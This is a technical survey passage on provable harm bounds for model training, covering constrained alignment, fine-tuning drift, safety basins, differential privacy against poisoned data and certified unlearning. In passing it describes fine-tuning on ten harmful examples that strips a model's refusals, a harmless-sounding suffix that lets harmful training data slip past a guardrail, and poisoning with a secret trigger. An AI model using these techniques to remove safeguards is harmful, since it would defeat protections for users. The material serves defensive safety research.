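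A control experiment by Betley and colleagues gives this design some support. Training on the same insecure code produced almost no broad misalignment when the user in the examples requested it for a computer security class. The context of an example can evidently change what a model learns from it. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a pre-trained language model with their objective and data format to look for safety advantages. Adding the insecure code to the training data, as a record of code that someone wrote, would test whether the format prevents broad misalignment.

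To save computation, a developer might train a capable Predictor from a pre-trained language model rather than from scratch. The theorem would still hold, with the pre-trained model replacing random weights as the starting distribution. But the argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ concerns randomly initialized networks, and a pre-trained model may already contain the coordinated patterns of behaviour that random networks almost never have.

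## Training under an explicit limit on harm, and fine-tuning afterwards

A developer who adds a safety term to the training loss has to choose its weight in advance. In constrained learning, the developer chooses how much harm to accept, and training finds the weight. Let $f(w)$ be the average loss on the main task and $h(w)$ the share of harmful answers on a set of safety prompts. The training problem is then

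$$\min_w f(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(w)\le c.$$

An exact solution would guarantee a harm bound of $c$ over the random choice of prompt and the sampling of the answer. In practice, the developer can only estimate $h$ from examples, and both $f$ and $h$ are non-convex in the weights.

### The price of harm

The Lagrangian turns the limit into a penalty:

$$\mathcal L(w,\mu)=f(w)+\mu\,(h(w)-c),\qquad \mu\ge 0.$$

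The dual variable $\mu \ge 0$ sets the weight of the harm penalty in the Lagrangian. For any network that respects the limit, the penalty is zero or negative. The lowest value of the Lagrangian is therefore no higher than $P^*$, the best loss that a network within the limit can achieve, whatever the value of $\mu$. The dual problem is to find the $\mu$ that maximizes this lowest value. The duality gap is $P^*$ minus this maximum.

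The primal-dual algorithm searches for the price and the network together.

1. Start with $\mu=0$.
2. Train a network to minimize the Lagrangian at the current price.
3. Measure the network's harm and subtract $c$.
4. Add $\eta$ times this difference to the price, where $\eta$ is a step size. If the result is negative, set the price to zero. Return to step 2.

Suppose only three networks are possible and the limit is 1%.

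| Network | Loss | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4% |
| B | 1.0 | 0% |
| C | 0.9 | 1% |

Network C is the best one within the limit, but no penalty on harm gives it the lowest Lagrangian. A has the lowest if the penalty per percentage point of harm is below 0.125, and B does if it is above. The dual value is 0.875, so the duality gap is 0.025. With $\eta=0.01$, the algorithm picks A five times and then repeats the cycle B, B, B, A forever. Harm averages 1% over a cycle, but every fourth network is A, which has a harm rate of 4%.

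The update rule alone gives a bound on average harm. Each round raises the multiplier by at least $\eta$ times the excess harm, so after $T$ rounds the average excess is at most $\mu_T/(\eta T)$. This holds for any loss, however badly step 2 goes, but the multiplier keeps growing if training never finds a network within the limit. In the example, the multiplier after 105 rounds is 0.15, so the average harm is at most 1.14%. A developer who deploys one of the 105 networks at random still has a 29% chance of deploying A.

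### Why the gap can be small

Non-convexity in the weights matters less than one might expect, because loss and harm depend only on the function the network computes. A function can splice A and B together by answering as A does on a quarter of all inputs and as B does on the rest. If that quarter is chosen suitably, the spliced function has a loss of 0.875 and a harm of 1%, which closes the gap. A theorem by Aleksei Lyapunov guarantees that such a quarter exists if no single input has positive probability. If splicing is allowed, the achievable pairs of loss and harm therefore form a convex set, even when neither quantity is convex in the weights.

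Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, use this idea to bound the gap for real parametric models. They assume that all losses lie between 0 and $B$ and change by at most $M$ per unit change in the output. The network must also be able to approximate every function in a certain convex class to within an average error of $\nu$, and some network must meet the limit with a margin $\xi$. Finally, either the losses are convex in the network's output, or the task is classification with continuous inputs and the class allows splicing. With one constraint and probability at least $1-5\delta$ over the training examples, some minimizer $\hat w$ of the Lagrangian at the best price then satisfies

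$$|P^*-\hat D^*|\le(1+\Delta)(M\nu+\zeta),\qquad h(\hat w)\le c+\zeta.$$

Here $\hat D^*$ is the dual value calculated from the data, and $\zeta$ is the error from estimating averages with a finite sample. $\Delta$ measures how large the multiplier on harm can get and is at most $B/\xi$. If $B=1$ and networks can get at most $\xi=0.01$ below the limit, the errors in the first inequality could be multiplied by 101. A strict limit therefore makes the loss harder to predict, but it does not weaken the bound on harm.

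That bound depends on $\zeta$. With a million safety examples and $\delta=0.001$, sampling error alone adds 0.19 percentage points, so under a limit of 0.1%, the tightest possible guarantee is a harm rate of at most 0.29%. The rest of $\zeta$ grows with the network's flexibility, for which VC dimension is a standard measure. For a VC dimension of 150 million, one of the paper's formulas gives $\zeta\approx47$, which makes the bound uninformative because a harm rate cannot exceed 1. Testing the finished network on fresh prompts avoids the error that comes from flexibility.

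The theorem also assumes that the non-convex Lagrangian has been minimized. For the algorithm, Chamon and colleagues assume that each training run gets within $\rho$ of the global minimum, and $\rho$ then appears in the bound on the loss. They justify this by citing evidence that stochastic gradient descent finds good local minima. Step 2 therefore still has the difficulty that strong convexity would have removed.

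Even perfect training does not guarantee that the last network respects the limit on harm. At the optimal Lagrange multiplier in the example, A and B have the same Lagrangian value, but only B respects the limit. Chamon and colleagues note that their result for the algorithm bounds the estimate of $P^*$ but does not show that the final network is nearly feasible. Their bound on harm applies to a network drawn at random from all the training rounds.

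Two later papers study individual networks. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) bounds the constraint violation of every minimizer at the optimal Lagrange multiplier, under further assumptions. The bound is proportional to $\sqrt\nu$, so reducing it tenfold requires reducing the approximation error $\nu$ a hundredfold. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) removes the approximation error for kernel methods, which are linear in a fixed and possibly infinite set of features, by allowing more complex functions as the amount of data grows. A property of the problem called the closure-realization gap remains. It is zero if the dual function has no kink at the optimal multiplier. The three-network example has a kink because the preferred network switches from A to B at a multiplier of 0.125. The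 paper's proof does not cover deep networks.

In one experiment, Chamon and colleagues required an image classifier to keep its loss on attacked images below a limit. Ordinary training gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images, but attacks that changed each pixel by at most 1% of its range cut this to below 15%. The constrained classifier was considerably more robust, and it was more accurate on clean images than one trained only on attacked images. The penalty weight on the constraint rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5, which no fixed weight could have reproduced. However, the theorems do not cover this experiment's training method, because it updated the weight after every pass through the data instead of waiting for training to finish.

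### A convex problem over answers

Prompts are discrete text, so a single prompt can have positive probability and the splicing argument does not strictly apply to language models. Their training problem is still convex, for a simpler reason. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to a fixed prompt, the expected reward and the expected harm are both linear in $\pi$. Developers usually also penalize the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a strength $\beta$ called the temperature. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) notes that this penalty makes the problem strongly convex in $\pi$, so it has a unique optimum.

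The optimum has a closed form. Let $r(y)$ be the reward and let $h(y)$ be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Apart from a constant, the objective at price $\mu$ is

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r-\mu h]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)-\mu h(y))/\beta}.$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, the best model is $\pi^*$, and any other model falls short by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) proves that the constrained problem has no duality gap. The problem's dual function has an explicit formula and is strongly convex near the optimal Lagrange multiplier. A developer can therefore find the multiplier first and then train the model once in the ordinary way.

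Suppose the reference model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, harmful and harmless answers earn the same reward, and $\mu/\beta=5$. At the optimum, the probability of harm is

$$\frac{0.01\,e^{-5}}{0.99+0.01\,e^{-5}}\approx0.007\%.$$

To meet a limit of 0.1% exactly, the ratio would have to be 2.31.

A trained network only approximates $\pi^*$. Suppose its divergence from $\pi^*$ is at most 0.001. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in the probability of any event to $\sqrt{0.001/2}$, so the probability of harm could be as high as 2.2%, more than the reference model's 1%. A tighter bound comes from sorting answers into harmful and harmless, which cannot increase the divergence. If $q$ is the probability of harm under $\pi^*$ and $p$ the probability under the trained network, then

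$$p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le0.001,$$

which allows $p$ to be at most about 0.07%. That is still ten times the harm at the optimum.

A higher price hardly helps, as these rates per million answers show.

| $\mu/\beta$ | Harm at the optimum | Two-outcome bound for the trained network | Pinsker bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 14,800 | 32,400 |
| 5 | 68 | 700 | 22,400 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 200 | 22,400 |
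| 20 | 0.00002 | 71 | 22,400 |

Raising the ratio from 5 to 20 makes harm at the optimum millions of times rarer but lowers the two-outcome bound only tenfold, because the approximation error dominates it. A divergence of 0.001 is also hard to reach, since at $\beta=0.1$ it requires the training objective to be within 0.0001 of its maximum. The problem is strongly convex in the answer probabilities but not in the weights, which are what training adjusts, and in the weights it is not convex at all. A developer could instead estimate the shortfall after training, since $Z$ is an average over the reference model's answers, but resolving a difference of 0.0001 takes many samples.

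Errors in the definition of $h$ are harder to fix. Suppose the harm classifier misses a tenth of the reference model's harmful answers. The penalty does not apply to those answers, so however large it is, the probability of harm at the optimum never falls below about 0.1%.

### Constrained alignment in practice

Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues published in 2023, applied the primal-dual method to language models. They used human judgements to train one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm, then alternated between updating the language model and updating the weight on the harm score. After three rounds of this on the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%. The constraint applied to the average score from the harm model, so it gave no proved limit on the share of harmful answers.

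*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) proves limits on the lost reward and the constraint violation for a method that learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The analysis gives every combination of prompt and answer its own parameter, and its limit on the error in the estimated reward grows with the square root of the number of combinations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt has $10^{25}$ possible five-token answers. For open-ended text, the proven limits are therefore too loose to guarantee anything at any realistic dataset size.

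Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn the constraint itself, a set of linear limits on the network's internal activations, from examples labelled safe or unsafe. While the model writes, an algorithm moves activations that violate a limit back into the permitted region. This greatly reduced the success of nine kinds of attack on three models without changing scores on a general knowledge test. The learned limits classified only 84% to 91% of test examples correctly, depending on the model, so keeping activations within them does not prove that an answer is harmless.

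### Fine-tuning close to a safe model

A network that meets a limit on harm may stop meeting it after further training. Huanran Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 10 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%.

Pinsker's inequality again gives a bound that needs no assumption about the loss:

$$\text{harm after}\ \le\ \text{harm before}+\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2},$$

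where KL is the average divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original over the prompts in question. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) proves a looser version, with $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ plus the rate at which a guardrail model misses harmful text. The inequality holds without the guardrail term, but the guardrail helps to keep the divergence small. It scores each part of a training example as the text unfolds. The model then imitates the parts that look safe and stays close to the original model on the parts that look unsafe.

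The paper tests this on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a dataset of only harmful examples. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, another model classified 3.3% of answers as safe after ordinary fine-tuning. The share rose to 79.2% when the examples flagged by the guardrail were simply removed, and to 89.4% with the new method, which still left more than a tenth of answers unsafe. Guardrails are also easy to evade. Adding a harmless-sounding ending to every harmful example raised the guardrail's miss rate from 3% to 34% and reduced the share of safe answers after simple filtering from 79.2% to 14.8%.

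Pinsker's inequality guarantees that harm increases by at most one percentage point only if the divergence over a whole answer is below 0.0002, an average of one millionth per token for a 200-token answer. The divergence must also be this small on the prompts where harm could occur, but the training penalty controls it only on the user's data.

### The trade-off between safety and capability

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Pin-Yu Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways to protect a model during fine-tuning. The first adds the loss on a safety dataset, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the fine-tuning loss. The paper measures safety by a gap $G_s$, the average KL divergence from the desired answers to the model's answers on the original safety prompts. If the desired answers are never harmful, this gap gives a harm bound of $1-e^{-G_s}$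 on those prompts. The bound is 0.1% for a gap of 0.001 and 63% for a gap of 1.

If the fine-tuning data and the original safety data match exactly, their proof gives

$$G_s\le\frac{2C}{\lambda},$$

where $C$ limits how large the logarithm of an answer's probability can be in absolute value. If the developer uses a substitute safety dataset, further terms measure how much it differs from the original. The corresponding bound on lost capability is $\lambda$ times the conflict between the two datasets on prompts that occur in both. With no shared prompts it is zero, and the trade-off disappears.

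With $C=100$, a safety gap of 0.01 requires $\lambda=20{,}000$. If 1% of the safety prompts also occur in the task data, and the desired safety and task answers to them differ by a divergence of 2, the bound on lost capability is 400, which is too large to be useful. Both bounds assume that training exactly minimizes the non-convex objective and that the network can give the desired answers on every prompt. In a real network, learning one prompt also changes the answers to others, so the trade-off may remain even when the safety and task prompts differ.

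The second way is to keep the weights within a distance $\epsilon$ of the safe model. If the safety loss changes by at most $L_s$ per unit of distance in that region, the safety gap grows by at most $L_s\epsilon$. This bound follows directly from the assumption, so its usefulness depends on the size of $L_s$. The collapse that Huanran Chen and colleagues found in the worst direction suggests that $L_s$ can be very large. The corresponding result for capability guarantees at least the improvement from one well-chosen gradient step, provided $\epsilon$ is large enough to allow that step.

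Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues tested the theory on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Safety loss was lower when the answers in the substitute dataset came from GPT-4, as in the original dataset, than when they came from an older model. The model lost the least capability when fine-tuned on code, which shares few prompts with general instructions. Limiting how far the weights could move preserved the original behaviour but restricted learning more than the safety dataset did. However, the "safety" data in these experiments were general instructions, such as summarizing and reasoning tasks, so the results measure how well the model retained earlier training rather than harm.

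### When a refusal is permanent

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, treat text generation as a Markov chain, in which the current text determines the probabilities of the next state. They assume that a model that has started to refuse never goes on to produce harmful content, and that each fine-tuning step adds a shrinking correction to the transition probabilities. If the corrections favour refusal and are large enough, their theorem puts the probability of leaving a refusal at no more than $\delta$ after

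$$T>\frac{\log(\delta(1-\gamma))}{\log\gamma}-1$$

steps, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the correction shrinks each time. For $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, 65 steps are enough.

The calculation is flawed because it can produce probabilities above 1. In the paper's own two-state example, the probability of staying in the refusal starts at 0.7 and rises to 0.7729 and then 0.8385. Continuing the same additions for 65 steps gives 1.43. Kao and colleagues note that the values can become too large and normalize them in their experiments. Even with that repair, the theorem covers only fine-tuning that encourages refusal, so it does not apply when a user fine-tunes on harmful answers, which pushes the probabilities the other way.

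### Safety basins

In 2024, ShengYun Peng and colleagues described safety basins in language models, regions around the trained weights where random changes barely affect safety. Huanran Chen and colleagues found that the safety basin was as wide as the basin for general language ability in their Llama and Qwen models, but much narrower in their Mistral model. They also fine-tuned Qwen on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. The basin was narrower and had steeper edges in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights than in a random direction.

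They turn the basin into a bound by adding Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to every weight when the model is used. Suppose the noisy model gives safe answers with probability $p$, averaged over the noise. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance $D$, the new noisy model gives safe answers with probability at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac D\sigma\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The bound holds for any loss and any fine-tuning data, including an attacker's. For a Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters, Huanran Chen and colleagues report $\sigma=0.003$ and $p\ge0.9$ on AdvBench, which gives these guarantees.

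| Distance moved | Guaranteed share of safe answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.003 | 61% |
| 0.005 | 35% |
| 0.01 | 2% |

These distances are tiny for a model of this size. The first step of Adam at a learning rate of 0.00001 moves every weight by about 0.00001, so the model moves a total distance of about 0.84, far beyond the range of the guarantee. The noise typically has a total length of about 250, but a random change of that size is much less dangerous than a small change in the worst direction.

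Adding noise to the weights during training can widen the basin. Huanran Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, and it could still hold a basic conversation under noise that made the original produce incoherent text. But under that noise it performed only about as well as a model without pre-training. They suggest adding noise during pre-training too. The guaranteed distance grows only in proportion to $\sigma$, so even a basin ten times wider would not cover that first step of Adam.

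## Bounding the effect of harmful training data

A developer can limit how much a few training examples can change the outcome of training, instead of limiting how far the weights move. This gives a bound that compares training with the harmful examples to training without them, and some versions hold without any assumption about the loss.

### Differential privacy as a harm bound

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a dataset. A randomized training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible results,

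$$P(M(D)\in S)\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta.$$

The set $S$ can be the failure region. The definition then gives a harm bound over training runs:

$$P(\text{harm with the example})\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{harm without it})+\delta.$$

Suppose training without the example produces a harmful network with probability 0.0001. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$, adding the example can raise that probability to at most $2.718\times0.0001+0.00001$, or about 0.00028.

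This kind of bound is most useful for harm that tests miss. A network trained without an attacker's poisoned examples is unlikely to respond to the attacker's secret trigger. If the poisoned examples can raise the probability of a response only slightly, a network trained on them is also unlikely to respond, and we can know this without finding the trigger.

The bound weakens quickly for groups of examples. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah et al., 2025) cites the standard rule that for $k$ examples, $\varepsilon$ becomes $k\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ becomes $ke^{k\varepsilon}\delta$. In the example above, the rule gives the following limits.

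| Harmful examples | Upper limit on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.028% |
| 2 | 0.089% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 8 | 54% |
| 9 or more | None |

Protection against larger groups of harmful examples requires a smaller $\varepsilon$. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment with ten harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers was 88.8%. Fine-tuning with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a tiny $\delta$ would have limited the average rate to about 4.9%, assuming that the rate would have stayed at 1.8% without those examples. The same protection against the 6,000 insecure-code examples that caused emergent misalignment would require $\varepsilon=1/6{,}000$.

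The same limit applies to helpful examples. Suppose half of training runs produce a harmful network when the developer leaves out a safety dataset, and the guarantee for that whole dataset is $\varepsilon=1$. Then at least 18% of runs still produce a harmful network when the developer includes it. A developer therefore has to apply the guarantee only to untrusted data, or accept a limit on how much safety training can help.

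### How far one example can move the minimum

Strong convexity limits the effect of an example without any added noise. Let the loss $f$ be an average over $n$ examples, each with a gradient no longer than $G$, plus any fixed penalty. At the minimum $w_*$, the gradient of $f$ is zero. Replacing one example changes the gradient there by at most $2G/n$. On a strongly convex loss, a gradient that small can occur only within $2G/(mn)$ of the new minimum $w_*'$, so

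$$\|w_*-w_*'\|\ \le\ \frac{2G}{mn}.$$

For the earlier regularized logistic regression, $G=1$ and $m=0.01$. With 100,000 examples, one example moves the minimum by at most 0.002. If every harmful parameter setting is farther than that from the minimum, no single example can make the trained model harmful. A thousand examples, or 1% of the data, can move the minimum by up to 2.

This limit also means that differential privacy requires little noise. For a shift of 0.002, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01 to each weight of the finished model is enough to achieve $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$.

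On a non-convex loss, a single training example can determine which minimum training reaches. Suppose the loss is $(w^2-1)^2$ plus a term $w/n$ from one example, which puts its lowest point near $w=-1$. Replacing that example with one that contributes $-w/n$ moves the lowest point to about 1. With $n=100{,}000$, the loss hardly changes, but its lowest point moves by about 2, which is a thousand times the limit of 0.002.

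Without a limit on how far one training example can move the weights, the noise has to cover the distance between any two networks that training could produce. If the weights form a vector of length at most 20, that distance can be 40, and the noise per weight has to be about 194, which would make the network useless.

### Noise at every step

The usual remedy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which limits each example's influence on each step. It clips every example's gradient, shortening it to a fixed length $C$ if it is longer, then sums the gradients in the batch and adds Gaussian noise proportional to $C$ before updating the weights. Annamalai (2024) explains in *It's Our Loss* that the privacy guarantee holds for any loss, because clipping always limits each example's contribution.

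The cost grows with the number of steps. If each of $T$ steps has a privacy parameter $\varepsilon_0$, a standard composition theorem gives a total of

$$\varepsilon_0\sqrt{2T\log(1/\delta')}+T\varepsilon_0\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon_0}-1}{e^{\varepsilon_0}+1},$$

where $\delta'$ is an extra failure probability. These are the totals for $\varepsilon_0=0.005$ and $\delta'=0.00001$.

| Steps | Total $\varepsilon$ | Factor by which one example can raise harm |
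|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 46,000 | 5.7 | About 300 |

The last row has as many steps as the language-model run of Meterez and colleagues. To keep the total constant, a developer has to increase the noise roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

### Privacy bounds that stop growing

The composition theorem assumes that the attacker sees the network after every training step, so a harm bound based on it covers every checkpoint at once. A developer who deploys only the final network needs a bound only for that network, and under strong convexity this bound stops growing after enough steps.

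A one-parameter quadratic loss with curvature $m$ shows why. Run noisy gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on two datasets that differ in one example. Each step adds at most $s=2\eta G/n$ to the gap between the two average results, but also shrinks the existing gap by the factor $c=1-\eta m$. The gap therefore never exceeds $s/(1-c)=2G/(mn)$, the same limit as for the minimum. The noise meanwhile builds up to a variance of $\sigma^2/(1-c^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance added at each step. After any number of steps, the final result reveals no more about the example than

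$$\frac{1+c}{1-c}$$

fully visible steps would. With $\eta=1$ and $m=0.01$, that is 199 steps. The 46,000-step run in the table would then have a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.34 instead of 5.7.

In 2022, Jiayuan Ye and Reza Shokri proved a bound of this kind for smooth, strongly convex losses. Separately that year, Jason Altschuler and Kunal Talwar proved one for smooth losses that are only convex, provided the weights stay in a bounded region. Asoodeh and Diaz's *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) assumes neither convexity nor smoothness, for a version of noisy stochastic gradient descent that clips gradients and moves the weights back whenever they leave a bounded region.

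Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, give one explicit formula based on the largest factor by which a gradient step can stretch the gap between two runs. This factor is $1-\eta m$ for a strongly convex loss, 1 for a convex loss and $1+\eta L$ for a smooth non-convex loss. In the non-convex case, the gap can grow to the full width of the allowed parameter region, so the noise has to mask a gap of that size.

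The non-convex ceiling can be too high to be useful. For example, with a region of diameter 40, a step size of 1, gradients of length at most 1, $L=0.1$ and 100,000 examples, all used in every step, the bound levels off at a value that ordinary composition reaches only after about 840 billion steps. For any shorter run, the new bound is no better than ordinary composition.

Without a bounded region, there may be no upper limit. Annamalai constructed a non-convex loss that makes each update store evidence from all earlier updates in the weights, so the final network reveals as much about an example as the whole sequence of checkpoints. This loss is artificial, and attacks on ordinary networks usually extract less than the theory allows. But the construction shows that no proof can improve the composition bound for every loss.

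### Certified unlearning

A developer who discovers harmful examples after training can retrain without them, but this is expensive. Certified unlearning modifies the existing network instead, with a guarantee that the result is statistically close to a network that never saw the deleted data. Formally, the two probabilities of any set of outcomes must satisfy the inequality of differential privacy in both directions. The harm bound follows as before:

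$$P(\text{harm after unlearning})\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{harm for the reference network})+\delta.$$

According to *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), a network trained with differential privacy already satisfies this guarantee. However, the noise required grows at least in proportion to the number of examples to delete. Unlearning can do better because the developer knows which examples to delete and can avoid using them from then on.

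#### Convex models

Chuan Guo and colleagues published an unlearning method for linear models in 2020. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the method as taking one Newton step, which divides the gradient on the retained data by the curvature. If the loss is quadratic and the curvature is computed on the retained data, this step reaches the new minimum exactly. With other convex losses, a small error remains and must be hidden with noise.

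In 2021, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Saeed Sharifi-Malvajerdi used ordinary gradient descent to remove the influence of deleted data. Their method continues training from the old minimum on the retained data, then adds noise to hide the remaining distance to the new minimum. If the condition number is 26, then 59 steps shrink that distance from 0.002 to 0.0002, so the method needs only a tenth of the noise it would need without those steps.

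Much of the newest work still concerns such models. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) allows the old and new minima to be far apart, but its working example is regularized regression with a linear model. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adapts the noise to the example being deleted, but when the original training is also noisy, its full guarantee covers only ridge regression. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) says its results should extend to some non-convex losses, provided the minimum stays within one strongly convex basin after the deletion.

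#### From convex models to networks

*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* adapts the Newton step by adding a constant $\lambda$ to every curvature. If the most negative curvature is $-0.21$, as at one point in the two-weight network, $\lambda$ has to exceed 0.21. In a direction with a curvature of 0.0001, the step then covers less than 0.05% of the distance to the new minimum. Most directions in a large network are nearly flat, so much of the deleted data's influence could remain there and would have to be masked by the noise. Koloskova and colleagues also note that the method requires knowing the smallest curvature at a unique optimum.

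*Langevin Unlearning* (2024) uses noisy gradient descent for both training and unlearning. After a deletion, training continues on the retained data, and the distribution of the weights moves towards the one that the retained data alone would produce. This takes fewer steps if the original training was more private. The proof relies on the convergence of Langevin dynamics, so barriers between valleys of the loss can make the guaranteed time exponentially long. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that the method's assumptions mostly restrict it to smooth convex tasks such as logistic regression.

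#### Networks without assumptions about the loss

Koloskova and colleagues' own method needs no convexity or smoothness. It shrinks the weight vector to a length of at most $C_0$, then fine-tunes on the retained data with gradients clipped to length $C_1$ and noise added at every step. Two runs from different networks start at most $2C_0$ apart, and each step of size $\gamma$ can push them at most $2\gamma C_1$ farther apart. The noise at each step hides part of this distance. Without weight decay, $T$ steps are enough if the noise variance per weight is

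$$\sigma^2=\frac{9\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2T}\,(C_0+\gamma C_1T)^2.$$

With $C_0=20$, $C_1=1$, $\gamma=0.01$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$, the noise is lowest at 2,000 steps, with a standard deviation of about 9 per weight at each step, compared with 194 for adding noise once. But a clipped gradient moves the whole weight vector by at most 0.01 per step, so training cannot correct for the noise while it is still being added.

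Weight decay reduces the noise needed, but the theorem requires it to remove more than half of each weight at every step. In one experiment, it removed exactly half of each weight at every step for 30 steps, which leaves about a billionth of the original weights. Accuracy fell almost to zero and then recovered faster than in retraining. Koloskova and colleagues attribute the recovery to information left over from the original network, although little of it can remain in the weights directly.

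In 2026, Dolgova and Stich reported in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* that this method reduced the accuracy of a small image transformer from 88% to below 20%. A further 300 steps of fine-tuning did not restore it. Their version divides the weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time. It also replaces the worst-case distance $2C_0$ with an estimate of the distance between networks trained with and without the deleted data.

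| Task | Unlearning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Koloskova and colleagues: network with 20,000 weights, to 40% accuracy | 10 epochs | 18 epochs |
| The same network, to 50% accuracy | 23 epochs | 30 epochs |
| Koloskova and colleagues: new layers on a frozen image network, 100 classes, to 60% accuracy | 32 epochs | 34 epochs |
| Dolgova and Stich: deletion of one of ten classes | 83.4% accuracy in 0.85 minutes | 86.1% accuracy in 46 minutes |

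In the third task, differentially private training never exceeded 20% accuracy in 50 epochs (passes through the data), even with $\varepsilon=50$, a value at which the guarantee is meaningless.

The large saving in the last row depends on the estimated distance, which Dolgova and Stich obtained from ten pairs of training runs. Even if all ten pairs stay within a limit, the chance that another pair exceeds it could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A harm bound that does not assume the limit holds would have to add that chance, which is far larger than a $\delta$ of 0.00001.

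Dolgova and Stich also explain why unlearning with a guarantee for arbitrary starting points can hardly take fewer steps than retraining. If unlearning makes the results from any two starting networks nearly indistinguishable, it must do so for a trained network and a random one. Suppose unlearning a trained network gives poor accuracy 1% of the time. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a tiny $\delta$, the same procedure applied to random weights then gives poor accuracy at most about 2.7% of the time. The procedure could therefore train a network from scratch in the same number of steps.

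In both papers, the reference network is a retrained network that has gone through the same noisy procedure. The guarantee therefore still holds if the noise destroys a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because it does the same to the reference network. The later fine-tuning has to restore that tendency.

### Enclosing every network that poisoned data could produce

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker et al., 2025) presents a method that requires neither noise nor convexity. The method computes a lower and an upper limit for every weight after each training step. Together, these limits enclose every network that training could produce if an attacker changed up to $n$ examples. If all the networks within the final limits are harmless, the attack cannot cause harm. This guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic, but it holds only for one initialization, one data order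 and one set of training settings.

Each step has three parts.

1. For each example, the method propagates the weight intervals through the network and back, which gives an interval for each entry of the gradient.
2. It assumes the worst about the attacker's choice. If the attacker can replace examples, training has to clip each gradient entry to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, so that no replacement has an unlimited effect.
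3. It updates the lower and upper limits of every weight with the most extreme average gradients.

With batches of 10,000, 100 replaced examples, $\kappa=1$ and a step size of 0.02, one step can widen the interval for a weight by up to 0.0008. Each step starts from the intervals computed in the previous one, and this causes most of the loss of precision. For example, on the loss $w^2/2$ with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent maps the interval from $-1$ to 1 to the interval from $-0.9$ to 0.9. Interval arithmetic treats a weight and its gradient as independent, so it returns the interval from $-1.1$ to 1.1. After 100 steps, the computed interval is about 14,000 times its original width, while the true one has shrunk to almost nothing. The method therefore cannot use the contraction that strong convexity provides. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require large batches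 or few passes through the data.

Exact optimization avoids much of this loss but is slow. For a 10-parameter model trained on 128 examples, one with a flipped label, the interval widths added up to 340 after 2 seconds. An exact formulation reduced the total to 15 but took 54 minutes.

The interval version has handled somewhat larger models. Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units to predict household electricity use. For retinal scans, they fine-tuned only the last layer of a small image network. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the model before fine-tuning until about 600 labels in each batch of 6,000 were wrong. In a convolutional network that steers self-driving cars, they trained only the final layers, which have 100, 50 and 10 units. These models are far smaller than current language models.

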